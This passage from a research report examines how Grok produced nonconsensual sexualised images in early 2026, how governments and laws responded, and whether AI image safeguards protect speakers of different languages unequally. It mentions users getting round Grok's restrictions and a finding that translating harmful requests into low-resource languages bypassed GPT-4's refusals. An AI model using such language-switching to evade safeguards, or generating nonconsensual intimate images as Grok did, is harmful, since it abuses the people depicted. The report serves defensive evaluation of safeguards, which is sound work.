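The share of images showing minimal attire fell from about half to under 10%, which is the clearest sign that safeguards can work quickly. Most of the drop came before X announced the new rule late on 14 January, so the limit on free users or some unannounced change may have caused it. The measure may also overstate the improvement, because Conger and colleagues found that Grok later ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

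On 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended, 29% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH had found were still publicly accessible on X.

Pictures from Grok's own site and app were often far more explicit than those on X. AI Forensics examined 2,000 users' conversations with Grok, and most of what it found there showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics does not explain in its brief how it chose these conversations, so they may not be typical, but they show that the tool could still make such material. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit fakes still on the Grok platform.

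### A restriction that depended on the user's country

The January changes also included a geoblock, a restriction that applies only in certain countries. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports xAI's statement that it would block such content where it broke local law. The rule for the Grok account gave users in every country some protection, but any further protection depended on national law.

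Under such a rule, if the law differed between Lisbon and Maputo, the same Portuguese prompt could produce a picture for a man in one city and be blocked for a man in the other, however well the filter handled Portuguese. A man in a country with a strict law would be blocked whether he wrote in English or Quechua, provided the block did not depend on analyzing the text of his request.

The geoblock depends on where the user is, not where the woman in the photograph lives. If a man in Kano uploads a picture of a woman in Leeds, British law may forbid what he is doing, but the tool would presumably apply its rule for Nigeria. A woman in a country with no such law would be better protected from users in Britain than from users in her own country.

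Protection by jurisdiction also leaves xAI to decide what each country's law forbids, until a regulator or court disagrees. The day after the announcement, the Associated Press used a free account based in California to make images of people in bikinis, although California's attorney general had just opened an investigation. Either xAI thought such images were legal there or the block did not work.

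Commercial incentives help explain why a company might restrict a feature by country. Conger and colleagues report that X's head of product described four days in early January as the busiest in the platform's history, although he did not mention the images. Restricting the feature in any country risks losing some of that activity, and where no relevant law exists, the company faces no fine for leaving it available. This explanation is an inference from the incentives, but it resembles the argument that platforms hire few reviewers in markets that bring little profit, since both suggest that companies spend least on protection where neglecting it costs them least.

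### The missing data on language

None of the main counts reports the languages of the requests or of the women in the pictures. CCDH did not look at prompts. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and reports that 83% of the requesters appeared to be men, but gives no breakdown by language.

The closest evidence is CIR's data on the locations of the 20 accounts that made the most requests in its sample. CIR found a location for 16 of them. Four were in the United States, two in Canada, and one each in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Spain and the UK. One gave its location only as Africa, and another claimed to be in the United States but had connected through the Russian version of the X app. At least six of the accounts were in countries where most people speak a language other than English, though their owners may have written to Grok in English.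 The data cannot show how common other languages were, because CIR found requests by searching for keywords. If the keywords were English, the search would have missed requests in Arabic or Indonesian.

Even less is known about the women. CCDH named some of the public figures it recognised, including the American singer Taylor Swift and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. AI Forensics counted more than 350 public figures, a third of them politicians. These are the people an outsider can identify, so they reveal little about the ordinary users whose photographs Grok altered. WIRED found edits involving saris and headscarves, which suggests that the victims were not all from English-speaking countries, but clothing does not reliably show which language a person speaks.

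Researchers could fill much of this gap with little work. AI Forensics already has 50,000 posts, which language identification software could sort in minutes. Comparing how often Grok complied in each language would take more work, because researchers would have to match requests with replies, but it would show directly whether the January safeguards worked as well in Arabic as in English.

### Blocking repeated phrases

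CIR's main technical proposal is to block the phrases that users copied from one another. More than half of the requests in its one-hour snapshot contained similar or repeated language whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone. CIR argues that a platform could easily detect and block these phrases with little effect on other uses of the tool.

The share is large enough to make blocking those phrases worthwhile, but even a perfect block could have left up to half of the requests untouched. Users would also change their wording. CIR expects this and says the list would need constant updating. On 9 January its analysts took 15 minutes to find two ways people were getting round the restrictions to make sexual images of children.

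CIR also points out that ChatGPT and Google's image tool Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards, produced far less visible abuse. That is weaker evidence for the safeguards than it looks, because images made with those tools are private unless a user shares them, while anyone could see the Grok account's replies. A researcher counting public posts would find more abuse on Grok even if all three tools complied with abusive requests equally often.

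An English phrase list might catch some requests from people who speak other languages, since the trend spread by copying and a man in Jakarta could paste an English command. To catch requests written in other languages, the platform would need a separate list for each language, written with help from native speakers. The rarer the language, the harder it would be to find enough repeated requests to learn from. CIR found a clear pattern across its sample from one hour of posts, but a week of Quechua requests might not contain the same phrase twice.

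A list of exact phrases would also miss many requests in Tamil, Kiswahili or Quechua, because of the same long words and varied spelling that trouble classifiers. A general language model that judges what a request means avoids much of this problem if it knows the language. Checking the finished picture avoids nearly all of it.

CIR's proposals about accounts don't require knowledge of the language. It recommends closer monitoring of people who make many sexualised requests, and temporary limits on new accounts that do so. Six of the 20 most active accounts had joined X in 2025. These measures would do little to stop a man who makes a single sexualised image of a colleague.

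### How governments responded

France opened an investigation on 2 January. On 8 January the European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and later that month it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general did the same two days later. A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general also wrote to xAI to demand more action.

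Malaysia and Indonesia went further and became the first countries to block access to Grok. Both had acted by 12 January, two days before X announced its broader restrictions. India issued a warning, demanded stricter controls and, according to Conger and colleagues, started an investigation. Brazil called for an investigation.

Blocking is fast and needs no cooperation from the company, but it takes the chatbot away from everyone in the country, including people who use it for homework. A block in Malaysia protects a woman there from a neighbour who would have used Grok, but somebody in Canada can still use it to alter her photograph. An investigation takes much longer, though it may lead the company to change the product for users everywhere.

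Nobody outside the company can tell which government, if any, prompted the restrictions of 14 January, because several acted within days of one another. Grok's own site and app could still make sexualised images after that date, although the UK government later claimed that its criticism had led to the removal of the function. By October, Ofcom had seen X deal with some harmful material faster but still had serious concerns about how well X removed illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

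### The rules by December 2026

Legislators in the United States, the UK and the EU have since added rules on both the images and the tools.

| Place | Deadline for removing an image | Rule on nudification tools | Possible penalty for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 hours after a valid request | Not part of the Take It Down Act | 53,088 dollars per violation |
| UK | 48 hours after a report | A crime to make or supply them | Up to 10% of global turnover |
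| EU | No fixed deadline | Illegal to sell, provide or use them | Up to 35 million euros or 7% of global turnover |

In the United States, the FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, began enforcing the Take It Down Act's removal rules on 19 May. The act covers websites and apps that host users' content. They must remove a reported nonconsensual intimate image and any duplicates, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A company that ignored 1,000 valid requests could face penalties of about $53 million. The deadline for removal starts only when a platform receives a valid request, so it does little for a woman who has not found the picture or cannot complete the request form.

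Since 6 February, it has been a crime in the UK to create an AI-made intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one, even if the tool never produces it (DLA Piper's *Algorithm To Advantage*). The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* sets out the 48-hour duty and the new offence of making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool. The act became law on 29 April (Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*), though duties in British acts often take effect later. Shultz and colleagues, who audited sexualised fakes of members of the European Parliament, contrast both countries' deadlines with the lack of one in the EU.

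The EU has concentrated on the tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December. It covers systems built for that purpose, such as nudification apps. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

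The second part is aimed at cases like Grok's and closes a gap that AI Forensics identified in January. The Digital Services Act covered Grok inside X but not its separate website and app, so a company could remove a feature from one and keep it on the other. The new ban applies to the AI system however people reach it.

The regulation's introductory text lists acceptable safeguards, including refusal training, prompt filters and checks on the output, but does not mention languages. A provider whose refusals worked in German but consistently failed in Maltese might well break the rule, because Maltese speakers are foreseeable users in the EU and the failure would be reproducible. That reading is untested, but it could be settled by the Commission's guidelines, which are in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

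The ban would not have covered many of the images in the January counts. It applies to exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, and to sexually explicit activity. It excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so it does not apply to an ordinary bikini edit or a picture of a woman without her headscarf. British law on sharing fakes is broader because, according to CIR, it includes pictures of someone's breasts or buttocks in underwear or see-through clothing. If a provider followed only these two laws, a request blocked in Manchester could go through in Munich, although German criminal law might still apply there.

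### Which countries can enforce their rules

The EU's ban took effect before some members could enforce it. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework. Belgium has chosen its postal and telecoms regulator for the main role, but its parliament has not passed the necessary law or set a date for a vote. Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban began.

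The Commission's AI Office helps enforce the ban, and people can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. App stores and search engines are a sensible place to start, because they have offices and assets that a regulator can reach, unlike an anonymous site abroad.

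The EU has the legal powers to act but has moved slowly. By 3 December, more than ten months after opening its formal investigation of X, the Commission had not reached a decision. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She warns that pressure from the US administration to relax enforcement could affect the outcome.

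A geoblock that applies only where an image is illegal offers much less protection in countries with weaker institutions. Bangladesh still had no law on image-based abuse in 2025, and without one the geoblock does not protect a woman in Dhaka. Indian police seldom open a formal case for a cybercrime complaint, and a company has less reason to fear ignoring a law that police rarely enforce.

Nudification sites, which need no typed request, are harder to control than Grok. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the European Parliament. On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten leading sites were still reachable in the EU. The only one that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law. Together the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, just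 over six million of them from the EU. Blocking access only in the EU would therefore leave the sites with more than four fifths of their visits, while shutting them down would also protect women in Chennai and Kano.

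## How far the moderation record supports a forecast

The case for expecting image safeguards to fail outside English rests largely on social media. The argument has four steps:

1. On social media, protection followed money, law and staff, so speakers of underserved languages got less of it.
2. Companies that offer image generators have similar reasons to spend more on some languages than on others.
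3. Several of their safeguards depend on the language of a request or a complaint.
4. Image generators will therefore also protect people unequally.

The forecast is an argument by analogy, and a list of similarities is not enough to support it. Whatever made protection unequal on social media must also be present at the AI companies and have the same effect there. The claim about social media has to be true as well, and it is only partly true.

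### Money, law and staff

Social media companies hired more reviewers for some languages than for others. Mukherjee and Mathew, who both work on safety or policy at technology companies, write in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* (2026) that most platforms invest where they have the most users. That explanation fits Burmese in 2015, but not Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, which have hundreds of millions of speakers and had less than a tenth as many reviewers per post on X as English. Advertising revenue per user might explain the differences in hiring better, but outsiders can't check that without revenue figures for each language.

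The evidence on the effect of law is weaker. Germany's Network Enforcement Act allowed fines of up to 50 million euros for systematically failing to remove illegal content such as hate speech. The law was in force in September 2022, when Tonneau and colleagues collected tweets and later checked which had been removed. They found no sign that Twitter was more likely to remove hateful tweets in German than in languages without a comparable law, though their sample could reveal only a large difference. One possible reason is that the German authorities had issued fines for faulty reporting and procedures, not for leaving posts up.

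Staff numbers also explain too little of the moderation failure to support the argument. English had far more reviewers than any other language on Twitter, but four in five hateful tweets were still visible five months later, with no clear difference between languages. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents suggesting that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. In their simulation, the larger teams did make a difference, so Twitter may have had enough English reviewers but assigned them to other work.

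The moderation record is good evidence that companies divided their effort unequally. It is much weaker evidence that English speakers were well protected, and anyone who assumes they were will overestimate the gap between languages.

### Incentives at AI companies

Google and Meta run both social networks and image generators, and xAI, which makes Grok, shares an owner with X. For most of 2025, xAI had two or three people working to prevent Grok's major harms, and it tied some of Grok's restrictions to national law. Both choices look much like social media companies' neglect of unprofitable markets.

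Protecting another language costs an AI company less than it costs a social media platform, however, because a prompt filter needs one good set of examples rather than a growing team of reviewers. The set may not have to be large. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter on standard English alone, the rates at which it wrongly flagged text in other dialects and in standard English differed by about 11 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training examples came from those dialects, the gap shrank to about a tenth of a point. English dialects have far more in common with each other than English has with Hausa, so a filter would need more Hausa examples than that.

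Social networks and AI companies also earn money differently. Tonneau and colleagues point out that divisive posts often attract engagement, so a social network can lose income by removing them. A fake nude made in a private chat earns the AI provider almost nothing. Grok was an exception because it posted its pictures publicly, and X had some of its busiest days during that time. An AI company also has a harder time than a social network avoiding legal responsibility, since its own system made the picture.

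These differences don't apply to complaints. Like moderation, investigating complaints takes more staff as use grows and brings in no money. AI companies therefore have much the same incentive as social networks to neglect complaints in small languages, but less reason to neglect filters.

### Safeguards that depend on language

The prompt filter, the trained refusal and the complaint process all depend on language, but they won't necessarily all fail in underserved languages. Social networks used to train a separate classifier for each language, so improving the English one did not help with Tamil. A single model now serves every language, and refusals learned in English partly carry over to the others.

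*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in recent models. The researchers tested the models with 1,235 prompts in English and Korean, 496 of them newly written and the rest taken from an earlier test. The prompts were attempts to draw out dangerous information about weapons, terrorism, crime and military secrets. For some prompts, the researchers also replaced American people and places with Korean ones. The models consistently gave less harmful answers to the Korean versions, although the researchers had expected the Korean settings to get past safeguards built around Western examples.

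The result partly depended on how the prompts were worded. Many used tricks such as role-play. When the researchers removed the tricks and asked directly, the closed commercial models were still slightly safer in Korean, but the open models were less safe in Korean. Requests for fake nudes are often direct, as the ones to Grok were, so the direct test is more relevant here.

Korean has plenty of digital text, so it can't stand in for Hausa. Lee and colleagues cite another study in which some leading models gave harmful answers more often in English than in lower-resource languages. That study attributes part of the pattern to the limited abilities of weaker models, so some of the apparent safety may be accidental. Lee and colleagues tested only text answers, not photo edits.

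How well safety training transfers to a language also seems to depend on which languages the model already knows well. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Quechua has no close relative with plenty of text, so its speakers may benefit less.

Checks that examine only the image are a more basic exception, because they could make outcomes nearly equal across languages even if every other safeguard is unequal.

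### Language models as moderators

The social media record may also be out of date, because companies are replacing the classifiers that produced it. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the previous ones covered about 80. Meta also reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems found more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* reports that Meta intends to replace more than 90% of its reviewers with AI for certain types of content by the end of the year.

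Meta gives no accuracy figures for individual languages. With more than five billion people online, the 2% left out would be at least 100 million people. The 98% may also include many people covered only through a second language, such as Quechua speakers who also speak Spanish.

Independent tests show that newer models are better on average, but not that the gap between languages is closing. Sabadin and colleagues ran an older type of toxicity classifier and newer guard models on the same sentences and scored how well each told hateful sentences from harmless ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

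| Language | Older classifier | Larger Qwen3Guard | Native speakers (comparable measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The older classifier was poor in every language and worst in English. The newer model was much better in English and Spanish, barely better in Arabic and worse in Hindi. A company that upgraded would improve its service for most users but create a gap between languages that had hardly existed before.

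Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a general language model that OpenAI has since replaced, on ordinary tweets. It caught most of the hateful ones only by wrongly flagging a great many harmless ones. They also measured how close the best conventional classifier placed hateful tweets to the top of a ranked list in each language, with 1 as a perfect score. The scores were 0.31 for French, 0.28 for Spanish, 0.21 for Portuguese, 0.12 for German, 0.11 for English, 0.08 for Arabic and Indonesian, and 0.02 for Turkish. English was not the best served, but the three languages with the lowest scores all come from outside western Europe.

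In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test of hate speech detection in South-East Asian languages, several open models struggled with Tamil and Tagalog, while most did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian. Further training on hateful posts from social media reduced wrongful flags in every model, but overall performance fell in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites two other reasons for caution. In one study, smaller models trained for the task beat language models given only instructions and a few examples on most of 16 datasets. In another, moderation systems built on different language models often disagreed about the same content.

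The results for African languages are more encouraging. Azime and colleagues tested ten of these languages and found that general language models recognised unsafe requests far better than guard models did. Small guard models that they trained on their own examples performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A shortage of suitable examples may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the languages.

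Most of these tests used hate speech, which even people find hard to judge. A request to undress someone in a photograph is usually easier to recognise, so a model that does badly on Arabic insults may still do well on Arabic requests for fake nudes. Language models probably moderate better than the older classifiers overall, and the strongest may do much better in some low-resource languages. Large gaps remain in the smaller models that many developers use as filters.

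### A simple model of the layers

Weaknesses in individual safeguards don't show how often abuse succeeds, because a request has to get past all of them. Let *f* be the share of abusive requests that the prompt filter blocks. Let *r* be the share of the remaining requests that the model refuses, and *c* the share of the resulting pictures that the image check catches. The share of requests that succeed is:

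(1 − *f*) × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*)

The values below are invented. The filter blocks 30% of abusive requests in English and 25% in another language, close to the rates that Kim and colleagues measured for OpenAI's moderation service in standard and Jamaican English. The model refuses 90% of the remaining abusive requests in English and 65% in the other language. In low-resource languages, the best recent models refuse more than 65%, but the worst open models have rates close to that.

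Without an image check, 7% of the English requests succeed (0.70 × 0.10), compared with 26.25% of requests in the other language (0.75 × 0.35), which are therefore 3.75 times as likely to succeed. If an image check catches 90% of the pictures in both languages, the success rates fall to 0.7% and about 2.6%. The gap shrinks from about 19 percentage points to about two, but the ratio remains 3.75.

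The gap is the better guide to harm because it measures how many more abusive pictures get through for every hundred requests. The ratio measures how unequally the company treats its users. An image check that treats every language alike can't change the ratio.

Nearly all of the inequality in this example comes from refusals. In the other language, success before the image check would fall from 26.25% to 7.5% with English-quality refusals, but only to 24.5% with an English-quality filter.

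The usual fairness measures can hide this. One that Mukherjee and Mathew describe divides the lower of two languages' true positive rates by the higher, so 1 means equal treatment. A request in the other language is almost four times as likely to succeed, but the filter would score 0.83 and the refusals 0.72, which look like modest shortfalls. The measure hides the difference because it compares how often the safeguards catch requests, while victims are harmed by the requests that get through.

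### When the layers fail together

Companies usually test each safeguard separately. Multiplying the failure rates gives the correct combined rate only if a request that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the model. That is doubtful when the safeguards share components. All three guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested had their worst results in Arabic and romanised Hindi, and all three were built on Alibaba's Qwen models. If a company used one of them as a filter and a Qwen model to generate the picture, both safeguards might fail on the same requests.

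Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in image generation. PromptGuard and Safe Latent Diffusion work differently but use the same prompt encoder. Both let through fewer harmful images when harmful prompts were in Jamaican English rather than standard English, by 9 and 12 percentage points according to one classifier. The researchers think the shared encoder is the most likely explanation. Here the shared error made both safeguards stricter, but with another dialect or language it could make both more lenient.

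The table shows how much such failures could matter, using the same invented values.

| Situation | English requests that succeed | Other-language requests that succeed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and refusal only | 7.0% | 26.3% | 3.75 |
| Image check catches 90% in both languages | 0.7% | 2.6% | 3.75 |
| Image check also reads the request, and catches 90% in English but 70% in the other language | 0.7% | 7.9% | 11.25 |
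| Image check catches 90%, but no safeguard covers one request in five | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.07 |

In the third row, the image check uses the request's text and misinterprets it more often in the other language. Protection is still far better than with no check, but the inequality is three times as great. OpenAI's monitor processes both text and images, so this could happen in practice, though nobody has published figures showing that it does.

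In the last row, a fifth of the abusive requests ask for something that none of the company's rules cover, such as a picture of a woman without her headscarf or in a man's arms. These requests all succeed. The two languages now look almost equally safe, but only because both groups are badly protected. The one-fifth share is invented, and the real share probably varies a lot between countries.

A man who fails once can also try again. If his attempts were independent, ten of them with the 90% image check would give him a 6.8% chance of getting a picture by asking in English and a 23.4% chance in the other language, almost cancelling the benefit of the check. Real attempts are not independent, because the check will probably catch a picture it has caught before. Still, a low success rate per request protects a woman much less if the company ignores repeated failures from the same account.

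### Tools without safeguards

The gap between languages matters less if an abuser can use a tool without safeguards, such as an unfiltered open model or a nudification app. The formula gives a success rate of 100% for such tools in every language, apart from technical failures.

Suppose that half of all abusive requests go to these tools and half to a generator with the 90% image check. Overall, 50.4% of English requests and 51.3% of those in other languages would succeed. If the protected generator blocked requests in other languages as well as it does in English, their overall success rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

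Safeguards on well-known products still matter, because finding a nudification site takes a little effort and perhaps money, while anyone could ask Grok with a short reply on X. The large number of images in January suggests that many people will make such pictures if it is easy. Nobody knows how many moved to other tools after X restricted Grok, so any estimate of the proportion who would give up is a guess.

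Users can also choose their language. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests to GPT-4 into low-resource languages raised their success rate from under 1% to nearly 80%. If an image generator had a similar weakness, a man who speaks only English could exploit it to abuse an English-speaking woman. A poor safeguard in Hausa would therefore put everyone whose photograph is online at risk, although Hausa speakers could encounter the weakness without looking for it.

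### Expectations and results

| Component | What the moderation record would suggest | What tests and cases have found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filters, missed abuse | More misses in underserved languages | Large gaps in guard models, much smaller ones in the best general models | Mixed |
| Prompt filters, wrongful flags | More harmless requests blocked | Depends on the filter, and some flag fewer because they understand less | Mixed |
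| Trained refusal | No direct evidence, but English training suggests weaker refusals elsewhere | Large gaps in older and some open models, almost none in the best recent ones | Mixed |
| Image checks | Unequal protection by language | No reason for a gap if the check uses only pixels, but errors vary with gender and possibly skin tone | Contradicted in principle, not yet tested |
| Complaints | Slow or no help for people who don't write a major language | Poor service even in English, and no figures by language from AI companies | Untested |
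| Protection in English | Much better than in other languages | Grok complied with plain English commands | Contradicted by one major case |
| Protection by country | Better where the law is strict | xAI blocked some images only where they were illegal | Confirmed, though the block may not have worked reliably |

None of these results confirms the forecast for a whole class of technical safeguard. The results for small guard models come closest, because these models repeat the older classifiers' pattern of missed abuse and in some languages do worse than the classifiers did. The record is a better guide to which countries a company will prioritize, since that depends more on the company's choices than on what its software can do.

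The mixed results also depend heavily on the product, as with the two models tested in Kiswahili. Researchers found less evidence of this on social media because they could rarely test two companies' systems on the same posts.

### A graded forecast

The forecasts below cover requests made before the end of 2027 to widely used commercial image generators. Unless stated otherwise, they concern explicit fakes of adults. The percentages are judgments, not calculated results.

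A fair test needs enough requests in each language. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that a system served equally well, with 100 test cases each and a true error rate of 10%. Chance alone produced an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. At that error rate, detecting one language with a 10-point disadvantage takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point disadvantage takes about 800. By a rough calculation, distinguishing the 0.7% and 2.6% in the worked example would take about 700. Testers could use images of consenting adults or invented people to avoid making fakes of real people without their consent.

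For people who write in English, which company's product they use will probably matter more than any difference between languages. Products with strong refusals and a reliable image check will block nearly all plain requests, while at least one popular product will let many through. Confidence in this forecast is about 85%, because the difference between Grok and more restrictive tools was so large. Sending identical requests to at least five popular generators, in English and several other major languages, would test it. The forecast would be wrong if the gap between the best and worst products in English were smaller than the gap between languages on the best product.

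Arabic, Hindi and Portuguese are widely spoken but have often received little investment. On the strongest image generators, abusive requests in these languages will probably succeed at most five percentage points more often than in English. Confidence in this forecast is about 70%. Recent models refuse well in major languages, but nobody has published a comparable test of photo edits. If a test with 800 requests per language, written by native speakers and including romanised and code-mixed ones, found a larger difference on any of the three leading products, the forecast would be wrong.

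Weaker products will probably (about 65%) still score at least ten points below English in at least one of those languages, because small guard models did so badly in Arabic and romanised Hindi. The forecast would be wrong if a representative set of smaller products scored within ten points of English in all three. Tamil results are harder to predict than Hindi results because Tamil has less high-quality text, despite having as many speakers as some major languages.

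For low-resource languages such as Hausa and Quechua, the main risk is a temporary rise in successful abuse as models learn to understand the language before they reliably refuse abusive requests in it. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests in African languages only because their answers were inadequate, and that protection will disappear as the models improve. At least one major generator will probably refuse abusive requests in one of these languages at a rate at least ten percentage points lower than in English (about 65% confidence). This forecast would be wrong if testers gave each major generator at least 200 requests per language, written by native speakers, counted misunderstandings separately from refusals, and found no gap that large.

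It is much less certain that more fakes will reach the women in the photographs, because a good image check could stop most of them. On a generator with such a check, there is about a 35% chance that requests in a low-resource language will succeed at least five percentage points more often than requests in English. Testing this would take about 800 requests per language and a record of which safeguard stopped each blocked request.

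The moderation record should be most useful for forecasting how AI companies handle complaints. A woman who writes only Hausa or Quechua will probably wait longer than an English speaker for a company to act on a fake image, and the difference will be greatest when the image contains no nudity and the reviewer has to understand her explanation. Confidence in this forecast is about 80%, although it is based on social media moderation and the cost of staff, not on direct measurements from AI companies. The forecast would be wrong if several companies resolved matched complaints about similar images as quickly and as often in Hausa or Quechua as in English.

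## Measures that would narrow the gap

Those forecasts are based on companies carrying on much as they do now. Researchers, activists and regulators have already tried remedies for many of the underlying weaknesses, but the evidence for these remedies is uneven, and most of it comes from text, while the harm here is in images.

### Balanced training data

Kim and colleagues trained their own filter, of the same type as the small classifier in their audit, to find out why filters treat dialects of English differently. They kept the training set at about 4,150 prompts and changed only the share written in the five dialects. They tested every version on prompts that were not in its training set, and ran each set-up ten times because training involves chance.

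One study compared three ways of training a filter on the same lopsided data. In ordinary training, software goes through the examples in small random batches and adjusts the filter to reduce its average error. If 0.5% of the examples are in dialect, only about one in eight batches of 24 will include a dialect prompt, so mistakes on dialect barely affect the average.

The second method leaves the data unchanged but fills each batch evenly from 12 groups, which are the harmful and the harmless prompts in each of the six varieties of English. A batch of 24 would then hold two prompts from each group, and the software would reuse the few dialect prompts it has to supply 20 of the 24. The third method also uses balanced batches, but it reduces the error of whichever group the filter currently handles worst instead of the average error.

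| Dialect share of training prompts | Training method | Accuracy for the worst-served group | Average gap in wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 0.5% | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 0.5% | Balanced batches | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 0.5% | Balanced batches and worst-group goal | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
| 1% | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| 83% (equal shares for all six varieties) | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

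Even with no dialect prompts in its training data, the filter's overall accuracy was 95%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. When dialect prompts made up 0.5% of the data, balancing the batches cut the gap by 2.2 points, and adding a training goal focused on the worst-performing group cut it by less than a tenth of a point more. Kim and colleagues conclude that exposure to the rare dialects accounted for most of the improvement. That makes sense, because once dialect prompts appear often in training, mistakes on them already weigh heavily in the average.

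The gain from balanced batches could be due to chance, because results with 0.5% dialect prompts varied widely between runs. Adding data had a much clearer effect: going from no dialect prompts to 1%, or about 40 prompts (eight per dialect), closed almost the entire gap.

Forty prompts will probably not be enough in practice. The harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the filter could score well by learning to tell the two sources apart. One language model wrote all the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and real speakers vary more. Almost all of the gap came from harmless prompts wrongly flagged, so the experiment can't show that balanced data would help a filter such as OpenAI's, which misses more abuse in dialect.

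Balanced training batches require almost no extra resources. Kim and colleagues consider a fully balanced dataset practically infeasible for marginalised dialects, but their results suggest that developers may not need one. Developers do need both harmful and harmless examples in each language, or the filter may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of harm, as an early version of HaloGuard did with non-Latin scripts. Retraining a separate filter does not improve safeguards such as PromptGuard, which rely on the image generator's own encoding of the prompt.

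### Multilingual safety training

Developers who want to teach a model to refuse harmful requests in more languages need examples of those requests in each language. Language models are the cheapest translators, but well-trained ones often refuse to translate such requests. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem with the template method described earlier, which removes the harmful words from a request before the model translates it.

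The training set started from 2,500 harmful English requests, with 500 held back for testing. Software turned the rest into harmful and harmless versions in 44 languages. A model trained on both kinds has to learn what makes a request harmful, because refusing every request with a suspicious sentence structure would count against it. For some templates, the software also used a "cultural card" for each language, which listed local groups, institutions and events. Other models checked the results, leaving about 1.8 million prompts.

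The team then trained four small open chat models further, first on examples of refusals and helpful answers, then on pairs of each model's own answers in which one was better. The table gives results before and after both stages. The first two result columns come from the multilingual test based on 200 separate requests.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
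|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Harmful answers fell in all four models, and the gains carried over to languages missing from the training set. However, scores on the maths test fell by 7 to 16 points, and Olmo's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from about 3% to 20%. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general training examples they mixed in caused some of the maths loss, in which case a better mixture would reduce it. A commercial developer would be unlikely to accept the current loss.

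Two tests that the team did not build suggest smaller gains. On one, the rate of unsafe answers fell in all four models, but it was already 2.1% or lower. On the other, which measures toxicity, the rate fell slightly in two models and rose slightly in two. Some of the large improvement in the table may therefore come from the similarity between the training and test prompts, which the same process produced from different requests.

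Requests with local terms were no harder to refuse on average than translated ones, but they exposed different failures. When only one version of a request got a harmful answer, it was the local version about 45% of the time, and testing only translated requests would have missed those failures. Trying only one set of words per template would also have missed about half of the templates that succeeded as attacks with at least one set.

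All of this concerns written requests and answers. To train an image generator the same way, a developer would have to pair each request with a photograph of either an invented person or an adult who had agreed to this use. The harmless pairs would matter even more than they do for text, because "change her outfit" can be an ordinary request.

### Tests that native speakers write

A developer needs a good Tamil test to tell whether retraining has worked in Tamil. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Of these, 27 measure safety and 10 measure general language ability. The paper scores each benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine qualities, such as whether native speakers wrote the questions and whether the benchmark reports results separately for each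 language.

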